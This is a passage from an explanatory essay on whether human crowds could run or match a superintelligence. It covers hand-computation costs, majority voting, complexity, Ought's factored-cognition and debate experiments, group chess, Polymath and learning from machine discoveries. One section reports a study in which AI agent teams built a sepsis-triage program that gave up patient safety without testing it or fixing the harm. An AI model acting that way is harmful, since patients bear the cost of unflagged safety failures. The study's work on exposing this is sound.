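| None | 38 hours | 44 years |
| 10 seconds | 76 hours | 87 years |
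| 1 minute | 11 days | 305 years |
| 1 day | 38 years | 377,000 years |

A crowd with telephones might manage ten seconds, while one that relied on the post would never finish.

Richardson's workers could have passed most of their results to the next desk, because over a few hours the weather in one square depends mostly on the squares around it. In a language model, a number from one layer usually affects thousands of numbers in the next, so it has to reach thousands of people. If the person who calculates it tells ten others, and each of them tells ten more, the number reaches 10,000 people in four rounds. These rounds would be in addition to the 13,750 steps, which don't include copying.

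Storage is a smaller problem for a crowd than for one person. At 1,000 numbers to a page, 100 billion parameters fill 100 million pages, or 250,000 books of 400 pages. A lone worker would need a large library and would spend much of the 63,000 years walking to the shelves. If 8 billion people shared the parameters, each would hold about a dozen, which would fit on a card. Workers can also erase old results and reuse the paper, but they can't reuse time, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*.

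### One slip in a thousand

Suppose each worker is careful and makes only one mistake in every thousand operations. The chance of doing a thousand operations without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For ten thousand, it is less than 1 in 20,000. A single token takes 200 billion operations, so the crowd would make about 200 million mistakes before producing it.

Many of these errors would do little harm, since a model already works with rounded numbers and an error in the last digit is like a little more rounding. But a misplaced decimal point could make one number a thousand times too large, and the error would spread to everything calculated from it.

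To reduce errors, the group could have three people do each operation and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each person independently makes one mistake per thousand operations, the chance that two or more are wrong is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million.

| People doing each operation | Chance that most are wrong | Wrong results per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 million |
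| 3 | 3 in a million | 600,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 2,000 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 7 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 1 in every 40 tokens |

The crowd has to vote often. If it worked out the whole token three times and compared only the results, each attempt would contain millions of mistakes and the three would probably all differ. Lyons, describing the same scheme for computers, says that each of the three copies can be a whole computer or as little as one adder.

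The table also assumes that whoever counts the votes never makes a mistake. Shannon explains why von Neumann thought this was the real difficulty. If the counter also makes a mistake once in a thousand times, the final result is wrong slightly more often than that, so three workers and a counter are no more reliable than one worker alone. Checking the count with a second vote would require another counter, who could also make mistakes, and so on without end.

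Von Neumann's better solution was to have many people do every step instead of relying on a single counter. For example, a thousand people do the same step. Before the next step, each of another thousand people asks three of them for the result and uses the answer that most of the three give. About one person in a thousand will be wrong at any stage, but the mistakes don't build up because each round of voting removes nearly all of the earlier ones. The final result is the one that nearly everyone in the group agrees on. This works only if people are fairly reliable at taking the vote. If they get it wrong more than one time in six, voting adds more mistakes than it removes.

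Von Neumann worked this out for simple devices that each pass on a yes or a no. In *Probabilistic Logics*, his lectures from 1952, the basic part is a "majority organ", which outputs the majority answer among its inputs. If one of its three inputs is always no, it outputs yes only when both of the others are yes. If one is always yes, it outputs yes when at least one of the others is yes. He proved that such organs, with a trick for representing "not", are enough to build any logical circuit. So a crowd could carry out any step of a computer program even if each person only reported the majority of three answers.

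In Shannon's example, though, reducing the failure rate from one in 200 to one in 10²⁰ takes 60,000 times as many devices. At the same ratio, all of humanity would need about 174 days to produce each token, instead of 250 seconds. The accuracy of the Mathematical Tables Project suggests that careful people who checked one another sensibly would probably need much less time.

All these figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Turing's first move was the sort of mistake that three chess players might all make, and then a vote would not have caught it. People who knew nothing about chess would have been less likely to make the same mistake.

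Mistakes matter less when people can check the final answer directly. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591, but anyone can multiply 43 by 37 to confirm that those are the factors. If a crowd running a superintelligence produced a set of factors or a proof, the workers could check it and start again if it was wrong. They couldn't check advice about a war or a marriage this way, so they would have to trust that they had done the arithmetic correctly.

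### Running a program and finding one

The estimates so far assume that the crowd starts with a trained model. Training one takes far more work than running it. At ten seconds per operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 8 billion people about 4 billion years, which is nearly the age of the Earth. A run ten times larger would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe. Training is also partly sequential, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the last one.

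With the same effort, the crowd could produce 500 trillion tokens from a model that already existed. A group that could run a superintelligence by hand, however slowly, would still have no realistic way to find its parameters by hand, so someone with a computer would have to supply them.

Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with suggesting that a program as capable as a person might run efficiently yet take an exponential amount of work to find. In that case, people could run the program easily if they had it but might never be able to write it. Present AI systems are some evidence against this, since companies have found very capable programs with a large but feasible amount of work. Nobody knows whether the same will be true of every program that would count as a superintelligence.

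### When a difference of degree becomes one of kind

Aaronson argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to whether a machine can compute something and too little to how long it takes. The difference between ten seconds and twenty has no philosophical importance, but he thinks some gaps are so large that we should treat them as differences of kind, like the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

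Complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Multiplying two numbers of *n* digits by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so numbers twice as long take four times the work. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps, each added digit doubles the work. Theorists call the first kind of growth polynomial, which is usually manageable in practice, and the second exponential, which usually isn't.

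*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) gives the example of a conference with 400 philosophers and 100 beds, where the 100 guests must not include any pair from a list of people who do not get along. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose the guests. (The paper's figure of 3 × 10²⁷ is far too low.) A supercomputer that could try 4 × 10¹⁷ of them a second would take more than 10⁷¹ years to try them all. But any one choice of 100 guests contains only 4,950 pairs, so a person spending ten seconds on each pair could check it by hand in under 14 hours. The P versus NP problem, which is still open, is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check can also be solved quickly.

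By this standard, running a language model by hand is a manageable problem. The same supercomputer does about 500 million times as many operations a second as all of humanity would in the estimate, but that factor stays the same however long the answer is. Complexity theorists normally ignore fixed factors, and their theory gives no reason to say a crowd differs in kind from a computer running the same program. It does distinguish in kind between methods. If the problem is large enough, a person using a good method will finish before any computer using an exponential one.

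A slowdown by a fixed factor can still decide whether the work is worth doing, depending on how long the answer would remain useful. Four billion years is too long to wait for any answer. Forty-four years would be reasonable for a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had wanted for three centuries, but far too long for advice on this year's harvest.

Exponential growth matters if the workers try to copy only a superintelligence's answers and not its steps. Aaronson describes a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, with the next reply written beside each one. The table is finite, so some program could pass any conversation test with a time limit. A clerk could use the table to simulate a superintelligence without calculating anything. However, a table covering questions of just 100 characters, using only letters and spaces, would need about 10¹⁴³ entries, and the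 observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

This also bears on Searle's Chinese room. Some of his critics say that he makes the rulebook sound like a giant lookup table, which obviously wouldn't understand anything. They argue that a rulebook short enough to exist would have to contain concepts and ways of reasoning, and so might understand. If they are right, whether a system has a mind could depend on how compact its program is. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but is reluctant to take a position. Šekrst and Skansi think speed also affects our judgement, because we are more tempted to see intelligence in a quick answer. They are probably right, but slowness is a poor reason to deny that a system is intelligent.

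### What "in principle" leaves out

These estimates don't refute the Turing-machine argument, which claims that people could run a superintelligence given enough time and paper. They only estimate how much is enough. Aaronson accepts the general point, saying that a machine that stops after 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps has an output just as definite as one that stops after ten. He thinks complexity theory helps little with whether one fact determines another, but a lot with whether a fact explains anything.

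It seems right to separate what people could do in principle from what they could do in practice. Given unlimited time, people following rules could produce any output a superintelligence could. But this has almost no bearing on whether they could compete with a superintelligence or check its work by repeating it, because both depend on how long the work takes.

Aaronson also asks why pencil and paper should be allowed when a computer isn't, since people made both to overcome their mental limits. Anyone who counts paper as part of what people can do needs a reason to exclude laptops, and with enough laptops people can run a large language model in seconds. The estimates in hours and years therefore depend on allowing pencil and paper but not computers.

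### Events that don't wait

The time a simulation takes does limit the in-principle claim when a system has to react to the world as it changes. A simulation has to match the system's outputs for the same inputs, and when a system drives a car, its inputs depend on what it did a moment ago. If a crowd took the system's place and needed 38 hours to produce each token, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 1,900 kilometres before the crowd produced the first token of an instruction to brake for a child in the road. The car would have crashed long before that, and the crowd would be receiving different inputs from the ones the real system would have received, so it would not be simulating the system, even slowly.

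More people would not help, because the steps that cause the delay have to happen in order. Even if everyone took only one second per step and delivery took no time, producing a token would take nearly four hours. Richardson could hope to keep up with the weather by hiring more people, because they would have three hours for each time step and could do most of the work within it at the same time.

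The crowd could drive a simulated car well if someone slowed the simulation to match their pace, but they would be too slow to drive a real one. They would also be too slow for a real negotiation, a battle or a chess game with a clock. Under the usual rules for fast chess, Turing's program would have lost to Glennie on time even if Turing had made no mistakes in running it by hand.

People who calculated by hand got round this slowness by doing the work in advance. A navigator at sea could not wait for someone to calculate a logarithm, so clerks spent years producing tables in which he could look it up in seconds. Slow workers can meet urgent needs in this way as long as they can predict them. A crowd running a superintelligence might similarly prepare plans for a flood or an epidemic decades before anyone needed them, but it could not prepare for an opponent who was able to think of something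 the crowd had not predicted.

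## What groups achieve when they divide up hard thinking

A crowd running a language model by hand is slow partly because each person does only one sum at a time. People who use their own judgement can take much bigger steps. Suppose a group wants to know how many cells an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog less than a centimetre long, has. One person estimates the frog's volume at 40 cubic millimetres, another estimates that a cell takes up a millionth of a cubic millimetre, and a third, who doesn't need to know anything about frogs, divides the first number by the second to get 40 million.

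*Factored Cognition*, by the American non-profit Ought, defines factored cognition as breaking down reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought wanted to know how far people can take this. The factored cognition hypothesis is that they can solve even very hard problems by splitting them into pieces, then splitting the pieces again until each is easy. Each piece has to make sense to the person doing it and be self-contained, so that someone can work on part of a physics problem without knowing that it is about physics.

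Without that last condition, the hypothesis would be trivially true, because clerks exchanging 1s and 0s can run any program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated something similar with the lambda calculus, the notation Church used to define computation. After a person had answered questions about how to evaluate two short expressions, the software could evaluate every other expression by reusing those answers, with no further help.

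If the hypothesis holds, many ordinary minds could together match one much better mind without any of them running a program they don't understand. Christiano's capability amplification depends on a similar hypothesis.

### Ten minutes per programmer

In autumn 2018, Ben Goldhaber and colleagues at Ought ran a relay for programmers. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are more than 190 million, so it helps to count them without listing them.

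Each player had ten minutes to read earlier players' notes and code and add something before leaving. The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 puzzles, each of which would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. They spent a total of 48 hours on the puzzles and solved four.

Even at 90 minutes a puzzle, one person could have solved 32 in that time. But the researchers warned that they had not made a rigorous comparison, and this comparison is unfair to the relay. The players divided their time among so many puzzles that each got an average of only 72 minutes' work, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people. Most players were new to working this way, and according to Ought some could not have solved the puzzles alone either. The researchers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of working.

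The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle without solving it. The puzzle was to count numbers like 9876543210, which contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. The players' program kept a record of which digits had appeared, but a mistake in one line marked the first digit as missing, so the program would not count 9876543210, where the 9 appears only at the start. The puzzle was complicated enough that no player found the mistake in their ten minutes.

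Players made the most progress when someone had left them a clear next task. One player could write a fast test for prime numbers in a single turn without understanding the rest of the puzzle. On other turns, the same player opened a ten-page document with no obvious next step and sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading it.

Time spent catching up on earlier players' work can make a relay fail quite suddenly. Suppose a puzzle needs 60 minutes of useful work and each player has ten minutes.

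| Minutes each player spends catching up | Players needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 hour |
| 5 | 12 | 2 hours |
| 8 | 30 | 5 hours |
| 9 | 60 | 10 hours |
| 10 | No number is enough | Never finishes |

The notes also tend to get longer as more players take turns, unless some players spend their turns tidying them up. A programmer working alone has to catch up only after a break.

### Trees of questions

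Ought also tried dividing problems into trees. One person receives a question and asks smaller questions about it. These go to people who can't see the rest of the tree but can ask questions of their own.

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly using reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. The organisers expected that people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more time and practice. They also concluded that short time limits made people frantic, and that limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters, would be better.

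The trees needed to produce an answer grew so large that Ought switched to checking answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which a judge has to decide what a critic thought of an album, but can read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts have read all of it, and each proposes an answer. One is honest and the other is trying to mislead the judge, but neither can invent quotations. The judge can ask up to six questions. Each question starts a new game, in which a different judge decides which expert has answered it honestly.

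These trees could also get very large. If every judge asked all six questions, there would be 216 judges three levels down. One game was still unfinished after more than two months, when 22 people had completed or begun 195 assignments. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, but found that a few people needed to work full-time on developing them. Ought had not yet shown that the method was reliable.

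Ought (2020) then tested much smaller trees. An expert read a film review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, with supporting evidence. Another expert chose quotations to rebut the claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument, and the group accepted a claim only if every step looked sound.

| What the judges had to go on | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Right overall |
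|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, with quotations for each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

This is a modest gain, since a group that rejected everything would have been right about half the time. The researchers also chose the rules for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the results. Three other rules they tried on the larger trees gave 55%, 59% and 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so a small change in the rule could change the verdict.

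One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotations, which included the words "rich kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the activists were older (one had graduated from college, for example), but the clues were scattered and hard to fit into a short quotation. In other reviews, the opinion emerged over a whole paragraph, and no single sentence revealed much of it. The researchers hoped larger trees might help with this, but they had not tested any.

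### Chess by vote

Chess gives a clearer measure of a group's ability, because the group can play someone whose strength is well known. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. The group played whichever move got the most votes, even if it had no majority. Each pair of moves took about two days, which left time for discussion, and four young players recommended moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

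The group played so well partly because of one of its advisers, Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She kept a record of every line of play people had suggested and how Kasparov could answer it. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about scientific collaboration, argues in *Kasparov versus the World* that this coordination made the group stronger than any of its members. He says it was arguably stronger than any player in history except Kasparov at his best. Kasparov could also read the group's discussion during the game.

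A single game is weak evidence for that, especially as some voters used chess programs. But organisation seems to have mattered. In 1996 Anatoly Karpov, another world champion, easily beat a group of internet voters, and the organisers of the Kasparov game added the advisers to avoid a repeat.

The largest game so far took place in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. According to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the group had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes over six weeks. The group drew after 32 moves by repeating a position three times. On average, only about one in nine of those who signed up voted on each move.

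The group almost made a game-losing mistake on its fifth move, when 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece. The move they played instead won by only 700 votes. In the Kasparov game, 35% had once been enough to win a vote. Plurality voting can choose a blunder that most people reject. If 35% want the blunder and the rest split 30%, 20% and 15% among three good moves, the blunder wins.

More players do not guarantee a better result. Paul notes in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a group of around 70,000 the year before Carlsen's game. But Carlsen had drawn with online voters before, in 2002, when he was 11.

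Neither the 1999 group nor the 2025 group came near the level of today's chess programs. The best programs are rated roughly 700 points above Carlsen's peak. Ratings for people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but a player rated 700 points below an opponent would expect to score less than two points in a hundred games.

One reason is that a group can only play moves that enough of its voters recognise as good. Another is that dividing up the search doesn't let people look very far ahead. If each side has about 30 possible moves at every turn, the next two moves by each side can go 810,000 ways, so 143,000 people would have about six each to examine. With one more move by each side, everyone would have about 5,000. A good program examines millions of positions a second and can skip most of the bad lines. People skip bad lines too, often very skilfully, but they have to explain their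 reasons to one another in words.

### Mathematics in public

The Polymath Project is probably the most successful example of a group dividing up hard thinking. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers invited anyone to help him solve a research problem on his blog. The problem concerned noughts and crosses in many dimensions, with three cells along each edge. If you fill in some fixed share of the cells, say 1%, and the number of dimensions is large enough, you can't avoid completing a line of three. Mathematicians had already proved this by advanced methods, and Gowers wanted a more elementary proof.

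After 37 days and about 800 substantial comments from 27 people, Gowers announced that the group had probably succeeded, and they later published the proof under a shared pseudonym. He compared the experience to driving a car after having to push one.

Polymath had advantages that the relay lacked. Contributors could read the whole discussion and take as long as they liked. Many were professional mathematicians, who could recognise a promising idea and check an argument. So Polymath shows that a group can think together about a hard problem, but not that its members can do so without seeing the whole discussion. Several later Polymath projects stalled before solving their main problem.

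### Are some groups good at everything?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single general factor of intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in the groups' scores. It was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its cleverest member. Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading other people's feelings and took turns speaking.

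Later researchers disagreed about whether a general factor explains how well a group performs across different tasks. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-analysed several studies and found little support for one. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, in new experiments published the same year, found that members' own intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and again found a general factor, which depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill.

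The larger analysis is better evidence that such a factor exists, though some of the researchers who proposed the factor also carried out the analysis. Even if they are right, their result only compares small groups with each other. It does not show that a group can solve problems far beyond its best member's ability, and groups of five may be a poor guide to groups of 100,000.

### Problems that don't fit through a short note

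People in Ought's experiments might have been bad at dividing up problems. The bottleneck argument is that nobody could divide some problems well, because too much information has to pass between the pieces.

Some tasks provably require one person to pass on everything they have read. For example, you read a row of 1,000 digits, each 1 or 0, and leave a note for a colleague who will never see the row. Someone will then ask your colleague for one of the digits, but you don't know which. If your note has room for only 100 digits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible notes but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rows, so many different rows must lead to the same note. If the question is about a digit where two of those rows differ, your colleague will give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. The same argument applies to any note shorter than the row, so the note must be at least as long as the row to guarantee a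 correct answer.

You can easily summarise a film review or a faulty program for someone else if you know what they will need. Otherwise, you may leave out an important detail because it seemed trivial when you read it.

Letting people talk back and forth doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose two people each have a list of the days they are free and want to know whether any day is on both lists. Theorists have proved that, in the worst case, the amount they need to tell each other grows in proportion to the number of days, even if they accept a small chance of error. The clerk who found a thief by comparing two lists of names avoided this only because he had both lists.

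People who share enough paper can always get by with short notes, as Turing's forgetful worker does, but their steps may then be too small to mean anything to them. Nobody has proved or disproved that every important problem can be divided into pieces that are both small and meaningful.

Defenders of the hypothesis can blame many of the failings of real organisations on members who want different things, a problem that copies of one well-meaning assistant would not have. But even people who want the same thing have to find out what the others know. During the pandemic, one group of housemates spent hours each week negotiating what they could safely do, even though they trusted one another. They saved a lot of time by agreeing that anyone could take a risk if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. With a price set, everyone knew how much their plans would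 cost the others, which had been the hard part to work out.

A better defence is that Ought's experiments were small. Amplification would use enormous numbers of model copies and could reuse answers to earlier questions. The failure of a few dozen people to finish a tree is weak evidence about what a million copies could do, but it is stronger evidence that dividing up thinking creates a lot of extra work, which would recur many times in a large tree.

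### Teams of AI agents

AI agents (language models that can use tools and act over many steps) can read one another's files much faster than people can, but splitting work among them can still lose something. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model.

In one test, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average to at least $1,445. Since no program could meet both goals, the test measured which goal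 the agents gave up rather than how well they could program.

Teams tended to give up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. This gap varied a lot. It was only about one and five points with two less capable models on the same task, and only three points with Mythos Preview on a test that involved keeping misinformation out of news recommendations.

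Agents in the sepsis teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that these differences account for 84% of the average gap on that task, though the differences explain the gap in the news test less well. Each agent stuck to its own part, as a good programmer on a team usually should.

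Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting those requirements, with permission to change anyone's files. Factored cognition tries to do without a member like this, who looks after the whole.

### Which tasks scale with people

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a broader study of AI agents, compared how well single agents and four kinds of team did their tasks when given the same total amount of computing. The table shows average success rates for four of the study's six sets of tasks.

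| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Making objects in a game | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The models were weaker than today's, so the exact rates matter less than the differences between tasks. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine what they find. Making a wall in the game takes three steps: looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. One team gave the recipe to one agent and had another check the materials, although any agent could see both at once. The team used much of its computing on messages.

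Mistakes also spread more easily through some teams than others. By one measure, agents that worked separately and pooled their results amplified errors by a factor of 17, compared with about four when a coordinator checked the work first.

The same distinction fits the human results, though people differ from these agents in many ways. Adding people helps most when they can gather facts separately, try different approaches, or check parts that don't affect one another. It also helps when someone can easily recognise the right answer among many suggestions. It helps much less when each step depends on the last, when the evidence makes sense only as a whole, or when newcomers need most of their time to catch up.

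Many real problems involve both kinds of work. In 2013 the mathematician Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are less than 70 million apart. A Polymath group examined each part of his proof for improvements and reduced the number to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method and reduced it to 600. The group combined his method with its own work and reduced it to 246.

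## Whether people can learn what machines discover

After James Maynard found a method for bounding the gaps between primes, the Polymath group learned it and improved on it. Machines now make discoveries too, so people can test Deutsch's claim that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything a stronger mind finds. If he is right, people should be able to learn what machines discover, though it might take them years. Otherwise, some machine discoveries should stay useful but opaque, like a drug that works although nobody can explain why.

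Neither side can quickly prove its case with this test. A discovery that nobody understands today may be in textbooks in ten years, and people who have learned a hundred discoveries may still be unable to learn the next one.

### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't already have. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

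When AlphaZero chooses a move, it looks ahead along many lines of play, and its neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They searched for candidate concepts, each a weighted sum of as few of these numbers as possible that separated the preferred line from the others at every step. For example, if AlphaZero preferred a line because it gained space, a sum that tracked space would be higher at every step of that line than in the rejected lines. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they used positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move.

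Most candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's move in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

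Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
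| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which made it worthwhile a few moves later for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count a queen as nine points and a bishop and a knight as six together. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

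The players probably learned something, but the evidence is weak. The study had only four players and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing strange solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. The researchers also acknowledge that it isn't clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, so a grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet state.

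The study also can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows, because the researchers showed people only concepts that had passed the teachability test. The pupil in that test was another version of AlphaZero, so nobody knows how many of the concepts that failed could have been learned by a grandmaster. Many may have been worthless, such as patterns that fitted only one position.

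### Passing on a machine's strategy

A discovery can also disappear if the people who learn it can't teach it to others. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this with 1,155 people and a game in which players make ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move. In one network, always taking the largest available reward earned 1,600 points, while accepting losses at the start opened better moves later and earned 2,650. People dislike losses, so they rarely try the better strategy.

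The researchers set up 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the first eight players were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. The people in the first generation had time for six networks. Players in each later generation saw the previous generation's average scores, chose a player to learn from, and copied that player's moves before solving new networks themselves.

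Of the 600 people in the groups without machines, only one discovered the better strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In all 15 groups with machines, somebody in the next generation learned it. Nine of these groups still had it in the last generation, three generations after anyone had learned directly from a machine, but the other six had lost it. The average advantage of the groups with machines also shrank, from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to 229 in the last.

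When the researchers asked players to describe their approach, about 30% to 50% of those in the later generations of the machine groups mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Many players could therefore both copy the strategy and state it, and they applied it to networks they had never seen. The next generation never saw the players' descriptions.

Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for people to adopt a machine's discovery permanently:

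- People would be unlikely to find it themselves.
- They can learn it and pass it on.
- They can see that it works better.

The researchers designed the game to meet all three. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help but couldn't learn or pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The third condition also mattered in a computer simulation, where machines no longer helped if learners chose at random whom to copy.

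The winning strategy, taking losses early to reach larger gains, fits in a sentence. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep an idea that their habits stopped them from finding, as both Deutsch and his critics would expect. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a harder case. Biologists use its predictions, but Brinkmann and colleagues say that it hasn't yet given people new intuitions about how proteins fold, and they class it as an unlearnable discovery. "Unlearnable" seems premature, since by saying "yet" they allow that somebody may learn from it later.

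### Checking, following, explaining and finding

People can relate to a discovery in several ways that are easy to confuse. For example, adding up the odd numbers in order, starting from 1, always gives a square: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. A short proof starts from 1, which is 1², and shows that adding the next odd number always gives the next square. If the total so far is *n*², the next odd number is 2*n* + 1, and *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

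A computer can *check* that the algebra is right. A pupil who *follows* the proof sees why each line leads to the next, but may still find the result a strange coincidence. A teacher can *explain* it by drawing one dot and adding L-shaped borders of dots to make larger and larger squares. Each border needs two more dots than the last, so the numbers being added are odd. *Finding* the result means thinking of it in the first place.

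Understanding a result, in the sense of being able to explain, adapt and judge it, requires more than following the argument for it. But people can understand results they didn't find themselves, as students do at school. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is the hardest current test of whether people can understand what machines find, because specialists had tried and failed to solve many of the same problems.

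### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns formulas that send each point to another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a formula never sends two neighbouring points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. A spiral staircase shows why this isn't obvious. Seen from above, neighbouring steps are in different places, but steps a full turn apart cover the same spot.

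In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that came from work with the AI model Claude Fable. One of its three parts is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*. Anyone can check that this equals 0 at (0, 0, −1/4), at (1, −3/2, 13/2) and at (−1, 3/2, 13/2). Each of the other two parts also has the same value at all three points, so the formula sends them to one place. A longer calculation shows that it never sends neighbouring points to the same place. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the counterexample independently with a proof-checking program, in an entry dated the day of the announcement. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes a department in London where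 the result was all anyone could talk about by lunchtime.

Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. For neighbouring points to stay apart, about 1,300 terms in a calculation have to cancel, but a typical formula of this size has only 120 numbers to adjust in each of its three parts, so a blind search would almost certainly have failed.

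Tao then shows where such a formula could come from. Multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one and you get a cubic, but the cubic doesn't tell you which pair you started with:

- (*x* − 1)(*x*² − 5*x* + 6) = *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6
- (*x* − 2)(*x*² − 4*x* + 3) = *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6
- (*x* − 3)(*x*² − 3*x* + 2) = *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6

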